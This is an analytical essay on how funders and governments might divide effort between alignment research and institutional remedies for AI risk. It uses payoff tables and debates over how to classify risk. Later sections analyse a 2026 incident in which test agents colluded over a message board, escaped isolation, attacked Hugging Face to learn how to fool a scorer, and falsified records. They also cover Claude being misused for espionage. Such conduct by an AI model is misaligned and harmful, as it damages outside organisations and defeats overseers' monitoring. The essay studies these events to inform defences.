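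A funder should also consider Critch's neglect ratings. He expected companies to take up interpretability to speed up product development, and warned that he might become less keen on it if they did. Interpretability and accountability were the two areas he rated highest, and by his reasoning accountability may now be the better choice.

### Does more reliable AI just arrive sooner?

Readers of the post questioned whether companies use alignment research this way. Paul Christiano said Critch seemed to assume that a company releases a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

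Invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose a system starts with 30 points each for reliability and speed, and gains 10 points in each every year. Extra alignment research adds 10 points of reliability at the start.

| When the company releases the system | Without the extra research | With the extra research |
|---|---|---|
| When reliability reaches 50 | After 2 years, with reliability of 50 | After 1 year, with reliability of 50 |
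| When reliability and speed add up to 100 | After 2 years, with reliability of 50 | After 18 months, with reliability of 55 |

Under the first rule, the research brings the release forward by a year and makes the product no safer. Under the second, it brings the release forward by six months but makes the product more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct.

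Companies don't all wait for the same level of reliability. Uber tested its cars on public roads when they were reportedly far less reliable than Waymo's. Those were test cars with human operators, so a company might require more reliability from a product it sells. In 2026, FAR.AI found that some leading developers had released chatbots without defences that their competitors already used.

Whether alignment research still helps probably depends on the kind of reliability it improves. Customers notice when an AI agent fails at a routine task, so companies will fix those failures even without foundation grants. Customers may never notice a one-in-a-million chance that the agent does something disastrous, and a company under pressure can leave that risk in place. Critch's low score is much more justified for research on routine failures than for research on rare and severe ones.

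Nisan, another commenter, raised a similar doubt. He would accept Critch's view if any AI product good enough to pass a company's internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits were also aligned well enough to avoid a catastrophe, but he didn't think that was true. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, was more confident in companies' incentives. He put the risk of an existential failure of intent alignment at about 10% if nobody made a special effort to protect the long-term future. Shah may therefore have agreed with Critch about how much companies would do by themselves, but he was much more optimistic that ordinary governance would handle the rest.

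### Can aligned systems sort out the rest?

Christiano also described how people might deal with many AI systems once each was aligned. Companies and governments could use the same techniques to make AI serve the whole organisation, and individuals could have AI systems represent them in markets and democracies. He agreed that many important problems would remain, but thought most of the work on institutions wouldn't look like AI research and that computer scientists might not be the best people to do it.

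Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't automatically make society healthier and may hasten its destruction. He wants AI systems that fit into society, by which he means that other people can see how a system works and that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he expects people to fight over what the systems are doing.

Gradual disempowerment shows why he might be right. A company could have a perfectly aligned AI adviser that warns of the long-term effects on society of replacing its analysts with AI, and still replace them because it would lose money by keeping them while its competitors replaced theirs. Better advice would help only if it led the companies to make an agreement or ask for a law.

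Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, separated the alignment of one system with one user from the alignment of all AI systems with society. She wasn't convinced that the second should be the main focus, and she listed what the choice depends on:

- how fast each kind of alignment would progress anyway
- how hard each one is
- whether progress on one requires progress on the other
- how bad it would be for most people if AI served only a small elite

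When setting priorities by class of risk, it is easy to miss that reducing structural risk may depend on ordinary alignment research. If nobody can align AI with society until they can align it with one person, a foundation that fears structural risk most should still fund ordinary alignment research first. Nisan gave the example of an AI that helps two people draw up a contract within limits that a third person has set. The AI must first be able to do what a person wants, and sloppy alignment may not be good enough for this.

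The argument for dependence on alignment is less convincing for accountability and auditing. A law can require a company to keep records before models are better aligned. A funder could reasonably start on these institutions now and leave AI negotiators until the underlying systems are more trustworthy.

The value of alignment research also depends on how suddenly powerful AI arrives. Another commenter, Ofer, suggested that someone who expected a sudden jump should be more optimistic about single/single research. If one system pulls far ahead of all others, whether it does what its operators want matters far more than how it interacts with weaker systems. Critch's concern is more pressing on the ecology picture, in which many kinds of AI develop side by side.

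### Showing that a rule can work

Critch believes that technical research can help governance a lot. He uses the term *governance demand* for social or political pressure to make AI have or avoid some large-scale effect, such as the demand that it be fair. Legislators are reluctant to require something that looks impossible, and companies can easily call a demand unreasonable when the necessary method is ten years of research away. It is much harder for them to do so once researchers have published a method that works. Critch therefore suggests that researchers try to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start on solutions, without exaggerating how good those solutions are.

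Some of his predictions have held up well. In 2020 he complained that a private laboratory could develop dangerous AI with almost no public rules for handling it, whereas drug companies need certification to work with synthetic viruses and must let outsiders audit their safety procedures. By 2026, developers of the largest models had legal duties in the EU, and Anthropic was calling for embedded evaluators and safety thresholds in American law. Such thresholds require tests that distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, which alignment researchers could help develop.

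Shah made a related argument for two areas that Critch scored at 1. Most rules about AI will be loosely worded, such as a rule that a chatbot must not deceive people into thinking it is human. A developer then has to turn the words into behaviour:

1. People decide which examples of behaviour satisfy the rule and which break it.
2. The developer uses the examples to train the model, with methods close to preference learning.
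3. Robustness research helps the developer make sure that the model keeps following the rule in situations the examples didn't cover.

Developers will do some alignment research to satisfy customers anyway. But customers may not demand the properties that a regulator would, so work on those properties needs other funding or a law that requires it.

Koen Holtman, who once worked for a medical equipment company, rated interpretability, fairness and accountability research lower than Critch did because he thought regulators didn't need to wait for it. Makers of medical devices have to document each step of development and quality control, and regulators can keep a device off the market if they don't like what they find. He argued that governments could apply the same system to AI immediately.

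Holtman is right about record-keeping. New research would have done little for Uber's regulators, who had the authority to oversee its tests but didn't use it well. But records are less useful if nobody knows which tests a safe model should pass. An inspector can confirm that a developer followed its procedures, but those procedures may miss a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. Governments should therefore start with record-keeping and fund better tests at the same time.

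Another commenter, Daniel Filan, warned that a demand from the public or a government isn't necessarily good, since established companies may have captured the regulator. Critch agreed that researchers should help only with legitimate demands. As with censorship, a technique that makes a model obey a loosely worded rule works just as well when the rule is bad.

### Agreements that rivals can check

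Interpretability may also help companies and countries trust one another. Critch thinks this could turn out to be its most important use. Institutions that rely heavily on AI may become hard for others to understand, and institutions that can't predict each other's actions have difficulty cooperating. He points to theoretical work in which some transparency between agents helps them cooperate.

Two developers that both fear a catastrophe could end their race if they had a reliable way to check on each other. Interpretability could provide part of that check by helping an evaluator tell whether a model has dangerous goals that ordinary tests missed. It can't show whether a developer is secretly training another model. Detecting that requires inspecting data centres and computing records.

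The evidence also has to convince people who distrust each other. A company's engineers may accept a probe the company built for its own model, but a rival could suspect the company of choosing one that finds nothing. A simple method that everyone can repeat may be more useful here than a slightly more accurate one that only the developer can run. Researchers would also need ways to share results without exposing a model's weights or training techniques.

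AI could help people reach agreements as well as check them. Christiano pointed out that aligned systems could help people negotiate or draft agreements. He was objecting to Critch's suggestion that using aligned AI to make the world safer essentially meant trying to take over the world. An AI mediator could search through far more possible deals than a human diplomat. But each side would need to know that the mediator wasn't secretly working for the other, so tests for hidden loyalties would be valuable here too.

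Dafoe's argument for cooperative AI suggests that aligning a system with one person isn't enough to make it a good negotiator. The most relevant research would train systems from different developers to cooperate even when their owners compete. Critch thinks this is the most promising kind of multi-agent training, since it could keep fleets of AI systems from getting into conflicts that would harm bystanders. But he warns that machines that cooperate well with each other could leave people out. For example, two pricing agents that learn to avoid a price war may benefit their owners but be terrible for customers.

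OpenAI ran all of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face, and better ordinary alignment could have prevented it. The attack is therefore weaker evidence about what happens when many aligned systems with different owners interact.

### When being careful costs less

A developer may skip safety work because it is expensive or slow, or because it makes the product worse. Alignment research can reduce these drawbacks, for example by automating tests that now take weeks. In the two-developer race, that raises the payoff from being careful.

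The next table shows what happens when research makes care more rewarding and changes nothing else. Its first row gives the original payoffs.

| Increase in the payoff from care | If the rival is careful: care / fast | If the rival is fast: care / fast | Likely outcome | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 5 | 1 / 2 | Both fast | 15% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 / 5 | 2.5 / 2 | One fast, one careful | 14% |
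| 2.5 | 5.5 / 5 | 3.5 / 2 | Both careful | 2% |

An increase of 1.5 makes care the better choice only against a fast rival. One developer will therefore probably go fast while the other is careful, and the risk falls by only one percentage point. With an increase of 2.5, care is better whatever the rival does, and the risk drops to 2%. This change happens once the increase passes 2, so research could greatly reduce the disadvantage of care for years with little visible effect, and then a small further improvement could remove most of the danger.

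Research that falls short of the threshold can still make a law more effective. Suppose a government charges developers 0.75 for going fast. The charge alone changes nothing, because going fast still yields 4.25 against a careful rival and 1.25 against a fast one, while care yields 3 and 1. If research also adds 1.5 to the payoff from care, care yields 4.5 against a careful rival and 2.5 against a fast one, so both developers become careful. The research alone would cut the risk to 14% and the charge alone would leave it at 15%, but together they cut it to 2%.

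Even less research is needed to end the race if the developers fear a catastrophe. In the earlier version, where each would lose 50 in a catastrophe, a developer with a fast rival gained only 0.5 by going fast instead of being careful, and one with a careful rival already did better by being careful. Research that raised the payoff from care by 0.6 would therefore make both developers careful without any charge or inspection.

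Critch and Krueger worry that solving the single/single problem could have the opposite effect, by making competing developers more willing to release their systems. The race example suggests when this would happen. A developer compares the payoffs from care and haste, so a method that raises both equally doesn't change its choice. If a method adds 2.5 to the payoff from care and 1 to the payoff from haste, care gains only 1.5 relative to haste, and the risk is again 14%. Larger profits for everyone might also attract more developers to the race.

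Learning from human feedback probably helps a company in a hurry as much as a careful one, because both benefit from a more helpful product. A cheaper test for dangerous behaviour mainly helps careful companies, because a company that was going to skip the test saves nothing when its price falls.

Some methods could also reduce the danger from developers who keep going fast. If a method added no time or expense and halved the chance that a hasty project ends in catastrophe, two fast developers would create a 7.5% risk instead of 15%. They might respond by taking on twice as many equally dangerous projects, which would bring the combined risk to 1 − 0.925², or about 14.4%. The number of projects would have to more than double to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely for most individual methods, although many small improvements together might do so.

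### Which alignment work to keep funding

In the earlier table of invented effects, institutional design removed more of the total risk than alignment research did when half of all risk was structural. To match it, alignment research would have to remove 20% of structural risk, four times as much as the table assumed. Ordinary work on making products more helpful is very unlikely to do that. Research that makes a particular law or agreement possible might do so, but its value depends on somebody passing the law or signing the agreement.

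Cheaper safety tests and monitoring are good candidates for a funder worried about races between AI developers, because they mainly benefit developers who would use them. Interpretability research remains valuable if it produces evidence that a regulator or a rival can check, but much less so if companies use it only to improve their products. Research on getting AI systems to follow loosely worded rules reliably is most useful where a government is already considering a rule, so researchers should talk to the people drafting it.

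A funder more worried about interactions between AI systems should consider funding methods for testing systems from several developers together, including tests for collusion against customers or the public. Developers have limited reason to pay for this work, since each is mainly responsible for its own product and may not want competitors to examine it. A public institute could host the tests.

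Alignment research helps least against gradual disempowerment. It could make AI delegates more trustworthy, and Critch hopes that computational social choice will help people govern a society that moves too fast for them to monitor. He wants people to do this research themselves before they hand such questions to AI, because otherwise they may be unable to tell whether its answers are reasonable. But neither trustworthy delegates nor better voting methods would restore workers' leverage in a strike or make a government depend on their taxes again.

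## Cases that fit more than one class

Choosing remedies by class is easiest when a harm has one main cause. Real harms often have several, and some researchers think that classifying harms at all leads people to the wrong remedies.

### Does "accident" let developers off?

David Krueger, who helped devise the classification by numbers of people and systems, argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that most of the existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. He expects developers to release systems recklessly because much of the harm would fall on other people. He thinks calling this an accident excuses people who should have known better, because the word suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming. He also objects to "misuse" because it suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view,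 most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit.

Several commenters defended the word "accident." Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or company was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, mentioned the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The presidential commission on it had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes wants a term that makes clear whether the people who switched on the AI wanted the catastrophe, because newcomers keep assuming he means catastrophes they wanted.

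Much of this disagreement is about what the word "accident" connotes, but Krueger also made a claim about remedies. He told Shah that talk of accidents makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. Whether he is right depends on how much a careful developer would lose to careless rivals, and we can't work that out from the fact that nobody intended the harm.

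Byrnes came to agree that accidents and misuse don't cover every AI risk. Suppose two countries each order an AGI to win a war, and humanity dies in the crossfire. Each AGI was trying to do what its generals wanted, and neither country may have acted maliciously.

Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, considered someone who tries to become a dictator but fails to align the AI. He would count the resulting disaster as an accident, because the person's intentions make no difference if the AI ignores them. That classification is reasonable for choosing technical research, but it hides the fact that keeping the AI away from the would-be dictator would also have prevented the disaster.

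### A scale borrowed from the law

Criminal law has terms for cases between a deliberate act and an innocent accident. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes the American Model Penal Code's four levels of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. English law also recognises *oblique intent*, where someone doesn't aim at a result but knows it will follow in the ordinary course of events if they achieve their aim. Krueger adapted Ashton's material in his post, and a commenter elsewhere proposed a five-step scale for AI. The last column below adds the remedy that seems to fit each step.

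| Step | What the developer knew about the harm | Promising remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted it | Keep the system out of their hands |
| Oblique intent | Knew it would follow | Ban the activity or make it costly |
| Recklessness | Knew it might follow | Penalties, and safety thresholds before release |
| Negligence | Should have known it might follow | Required tests, standards, better information |
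| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | Research, and limits on what a surprise can damage |

The scale is most useful in the middle, where Krueger thinks most of the danger lies. Better information about a risk could change what a negligent developer does, but it will have little effect on a reckless one, who already knows about the risk and has decided to take it.

Bensinger thought that a researcher who hears a term like "recklessness risk" may notice no reckless feelings in themselves and conclude that the problem lies with somebody else. Arguments about people's psychology may also distract from the properties of the AI.

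The scale also rates one actor at a time. In the race between two developers, both are reckless because they know that going fast is dangerous. But making just one of them careful reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 14%. An actor's rating can therefore show that they deserve blame without showing whether changing their behaviour alone would reduce the risk by much.

### Can a share of the risk be structural?

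In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone, like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, treat structure mainly as a perspective on risk. Since anyone can look for structural causes behind any risk, including misuse and accidents, they think it makes no sense on this view to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. They would instead ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other interventions.

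This is a problem for the earlier calculations, which divided all risk into shares such as 70/20/10. Suppose we split 100 units of expected harm by what could prevent them:

- better-aligned systems alone could prevent 40 units
- better incentives alone could prevent 20
- either one could prevent 30
- access controls alone could prevent 10.

The foundation's first priority depends on how it classifies the 30 shared units, even though the risks themselves stay the same. If we count the shared units as misalignment, the split between misalignment, misuse and structural risk is 70/10/20. With the invented percentages from before, alignment research then removes 22.5% of the total and institutional design removes 13%. If we count the shared units as structural, the split is 40/10/50, and institutional design removes 17.5% while alignment research removes 15%.

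A share can still be meaningful under a strict definition like DeepMind's, which excludes harms that changing one person or system would have prevented. Structural harm would then be the 20 units that only better incentives could prevent. But better incentives could prevent 50 units in total, so a foundation would be wrong to treat 20 as the limit.

Clarke and Whittlestone keep two narrower categories. One contains AI risks with structural causes, such as a company trading safety for performance. The other contains risks that don't look like AI risks but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war. Krueger thought this distinction valuable. It helps in deciding whom to consult, because people who know about the second kind of risk may never have worked on AI.

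### Ngo's case for dropping the line

Richard Ngo would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment, which nearly everyone else keeps. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he notes that AI systems are turning from tools into agents. Someone who wants to misuse an agent will tell it to do something, and what follows may look much the same as if the agent had thought of it by itself.

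He first argues that the distinction matters little for technical work, because each problem on one side resembles one on the other.

| Misalignment | Misuse |
|---|---|
| Monitoring what an AI does | Monitoring what users do with it |
| Detecting a model that will turn against its developer later | Detecting a backdoor that somebody has hidden in a model |
| Stopping one AI from sending another a message that makes it misbehave | Stopping a person from doing the same with a jailbreak |
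| An AI that goes rogue | A few people who concentrate power |

His second argument is about governance, where he thinks it matters more who the actor is. People usually discuss biological weapons as something terrorists might build with openly available AI, which is a reason to restrict access to it. But states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. States will have powerful AI whether or not it is open, so someone who fears states might want more open models to help with defence. Misalignment also varies with the actor. A misaligned system on one server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a major military has deployed widely.

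Ngo proposes worrying about *misaligned coalitions*, groups of people and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately. He says we usually don't need to know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge. The coalition's size matters more, because the danger from small coalitions comes from spreading AI too widely, while the danger from large ones comes from concentrating it.

His technical argument is convincing for monitoring and model testing, but much less so for stopping the harm at its source. An identity check can keep out a terrorist but does nothing about an agent that its own developer is running, whereas retraining can change only the agent's goals. The governance argument is stronger, and it matches the difference between outsider and insider misuse. But a coalition that grabs power is a narrow category, and it doesn't cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which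 were trying to pass a test.

### Was the Hugging Face breach misalignment?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures how well they can turn software flaws into working attacks. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment without internet access. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for each other, and later a way to access the internet.

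At first, it seemed the breach could have been a simple mistake. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. A Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's own report thought the agent wasn't trying to break things. If the agents had misunderstood the limits of their task, clearer instructions might have been enough.

A month later, an outside investigation made that much harder to believe. OpenAI let two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research examine about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Those 700 recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their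 task, but joined to help their peers and support the group's research into cheating.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, not to get the answers, which they had learned to generate within hours. They believed the scorer would also check whether they had found the answers in the intended way. The scorer OpenAI used made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

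This fits the definition of misalignment, because the agents knowingly acted against what their developer intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training sometimes rewarded the cheating, which suggests that OpenAI should change what it rewards.

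Some of the evidence is harder to classify. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. If that preliminary result holds up, the agents' behaviour depended heavily on their setting, and changing the setting may fix the problem much faster than retraining the model.

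The outside investigators were cautious about their findings. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators searched for agents that tried to deceive people as well as the scorer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents seemed motivated to do this only rarely.

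### Or careless containment?

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the board. They advised that nobody needed to stop it.
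- **5 July:** After the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They removed the access and fixed the flaws they knew about.
- **7 July:** The cyber tests resumed. Agents had built a new message board by the next day.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

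Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of the warnings and failed to act on others. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it didn't run them on the tests involved. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident.

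Anyone who reads the breach this way will put isolation, monitoring and a clear duty to respond first, and can still accept everything METR found about the agents' motives. A laboratory that tests how well a model can attack computers should expect the model to attack whatever it can reach.

OpenAI could look reckless or merely negligent on the legal scale, depending on whose knowledge counts as the company's. The staff who handled the June alert knew about the message board, but the leaders of the July response didn't appreciate what it meant. This gap is also a reason to change how the company passes on warnings internally, because telling individual employees to be careful would not have combined what the two groups knew.

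DeepMind's risk areas only partly cover this reading. They include isolation and monitoring as the second line of defence against a misaligned model. But the failure to act on a warning was a human mistake, and the area for mistakes covers only those that an AI makes. Krueger could fairly cite the case as an example of how talk of rogue agents hides negligence. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

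### Or the pressure to keep up?

In the third reading, the cause is competition. Stopping an evaluation can delay a product. OpenAI says its response to the breach required a lot of engineering and led to significant costs and delays in its frontier research. A company whose rivals are a few months behind has a reason to avoid such delays, which may help explain why working monitors didn't cover some of its riskiest tests.

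There is little direct evidence for this. OpenAI has not said in its published accounts that commercial pressure kept the run going in June, and the outside investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The staff may instead have misjudged an unfamiliar situation.

On a strict definition, the breach was not structural, because OpenAI could have prevented it by running monitors it already had, whatever its competitors did. A structural perspective is still useful for asking whether the next company under the same pressure would leave the same gap. To answer that, an investigator would need to know who decided not to monitor these tests, what monitoring would have cost, and whether anyone had a deadline in mind.

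### What people did about it

The responses drew on all three readings.

| Reading | What to fix first | OpenAI's response | Responses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | What training rewards | Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and training to distrust unauthorised instructions | METR's call for independent investigations of root causes |
| Careless containment | Isolation, monitoring, response | Stricter isolation, monitoring of tool-using tests of its strongest models, clearer authority to stop them | Anthropic's offer to embed outside evaluators, which OpenAI matched |
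| Competitive pressure | The incentives of all leading developers | A pause in some training, with its largest planned run on hold | Amodei's call to slow down, and the voluntary White House accord |

OpenAI dealt with containment first. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym and cut its test environments off from outside networks. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. Changes to alignment training take much longer, since they affect only the models that go through the new training. The order therefore shows which remedies were quick, but it is weak evidence of which cause OpenAI thought most important.

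In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Perhaps the most useful change is that, after the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and it helps whether the cause is a misaligned model, a misconfigured test or an intruder.

METR called for a broader investigation than the one OpenAI had allowed, which didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search the training data for similar incidents, and suggests experiments that remove part of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. These methods could show whether a fix to training addresses the cause or only this symptom.

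Governments took little binding action. The auditors in the White House accord might catch careless containment, but the accord is voluntary. There is little direct evidence of competitive pressure in this case, so the breach alone may not justify strict limits on the whole industry. It better supports a modest rule requiring developers to monitor dangerous tests and report escapes. Such a rule would place similar burdens on every developer, so following it wouldn't put anyone at a disadvantage.

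### When people set the goal

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign that used AI agents to break into computer systems. It judged that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. People chose the targets and made a few key decisions in each attack, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. These are Anthropic's own figures, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for others to check them.

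This was misuse by outsiders, so Anthropic banned the accounts, told the victims and the authorities, and improved its tools for detecting similar activity. Those measures would not have helped OpenAI, which had no hostile customer to ban and had to shut down its own model.

Misuse doesn't fully describe Claude's part, however. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked harmless and claimed to be testing defences for a security company, so Claude was to some extent mistaken about what it was doing. A model better at recognising the purpose behind a series of small requests would help in this case. The agents at OpenAI, by contrast, knew that they were exceeding their task and acted anyway.

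The two cases also differ in who gave permission. In the spying campaign, people approved the important steps. At OpenAI, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which the first took as authorisation. Both cases call for agents that check whether an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it, but the checks differ. OpenAI's agents needed to know that another agent couldn't widen their permissions. Claude needed a way to verify that its users really worked for a security company and had their targets' consent, which is hard without identity checks outside the model.

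Ngo is largely right that the distinction between misuse and misalignment doesn't matter for the organisations under attack, because they have to fix the same flaws and notice the same suspicious activity whoever set the goal. OpenAI expects criminals and spies to start using large groups of cooperating agents on purpose. An attack could then begin as misuse and turn into misalignment if the agents adopt goals from each other that the attackers never gave them.

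### When to combine remedies

Shah and colleagues propose combining mitigations in mixed cases and leave measures designed for particular combinations to future work. How well this works depends on how the causes interact.

Some cases happen only if several things go wrong. For the Hugging Face breach, agents had to attempt an attack, the test environment had to fail, and nobody could stop them in time. Suppose the chances were 20%, 50% and 50%. The chance of a breach would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%. Halving any one of the three would reduce it to 2.5%, so it makes sense to start with whichever is easiest to halve, regardless of its class. Halving all three would reduce it to about 0.6%, which is why combining remedies is good advice here.

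In other cases, either cause can produce the same harm on its own. Suppose a hospital faces an 8% chance each year that criminals will use an AI agent to break into its systems, and a 2% chance that an agent will break in unprompted. Halving the first risk removes about four percentage points, and halving the second removes about one. How much risk falls in each class therefore matters a great deal, and dividing effort evenly between them would waste some of it.

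The first calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but a capable agent may attack several of them at once. The agents at OpenAI tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, while OpenAI says that no attempt it saw affected the records its graders and monitors read. If agents get better at falsifying records, misalignment will weaken monitoring too, and the real risk will be higher than the calculated one. OpenAI therefore recommends overlapping, independent controls.

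Remedies for different classes can also interfere with each other. Testing how well a model can carry out cyberattacks is a standard precaution against misuse, but it requires turning off some safeguards to measure the model's full abilities. In July 2026, such testing gave misaligned agents the opportunity to attack. Developers should therefore strengthen containment before testing, even though this delays the test and perhaps the release.

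Limited staff and money force a choice even when remedies don't conflict. A developer that has just had a breach like OpenAI's should probably assign its security engineers to monitoring and isolation first, because those can prevent a repeat within weeks. Its alignment researchers shouldn't wait for that work to finish, since a more capable model may find a way around the new controls.

A legislature can't retrain a model, and it may have time for only one AI bill. A duty to monitor dangerous tests and report escapes would be a good choice, because it addresses careless containment directly and makes evidence of misalignment public. A legislature more worried about spies using commercial models would do better to start with identity checks and help for the organisations under attack.

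METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it relied on free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. A foundation's grants could cover such costs and let investigators stay longer than six days. Grants would not give investigators access to a company, though. OpenAI invited these investigators, and another company could decline to.
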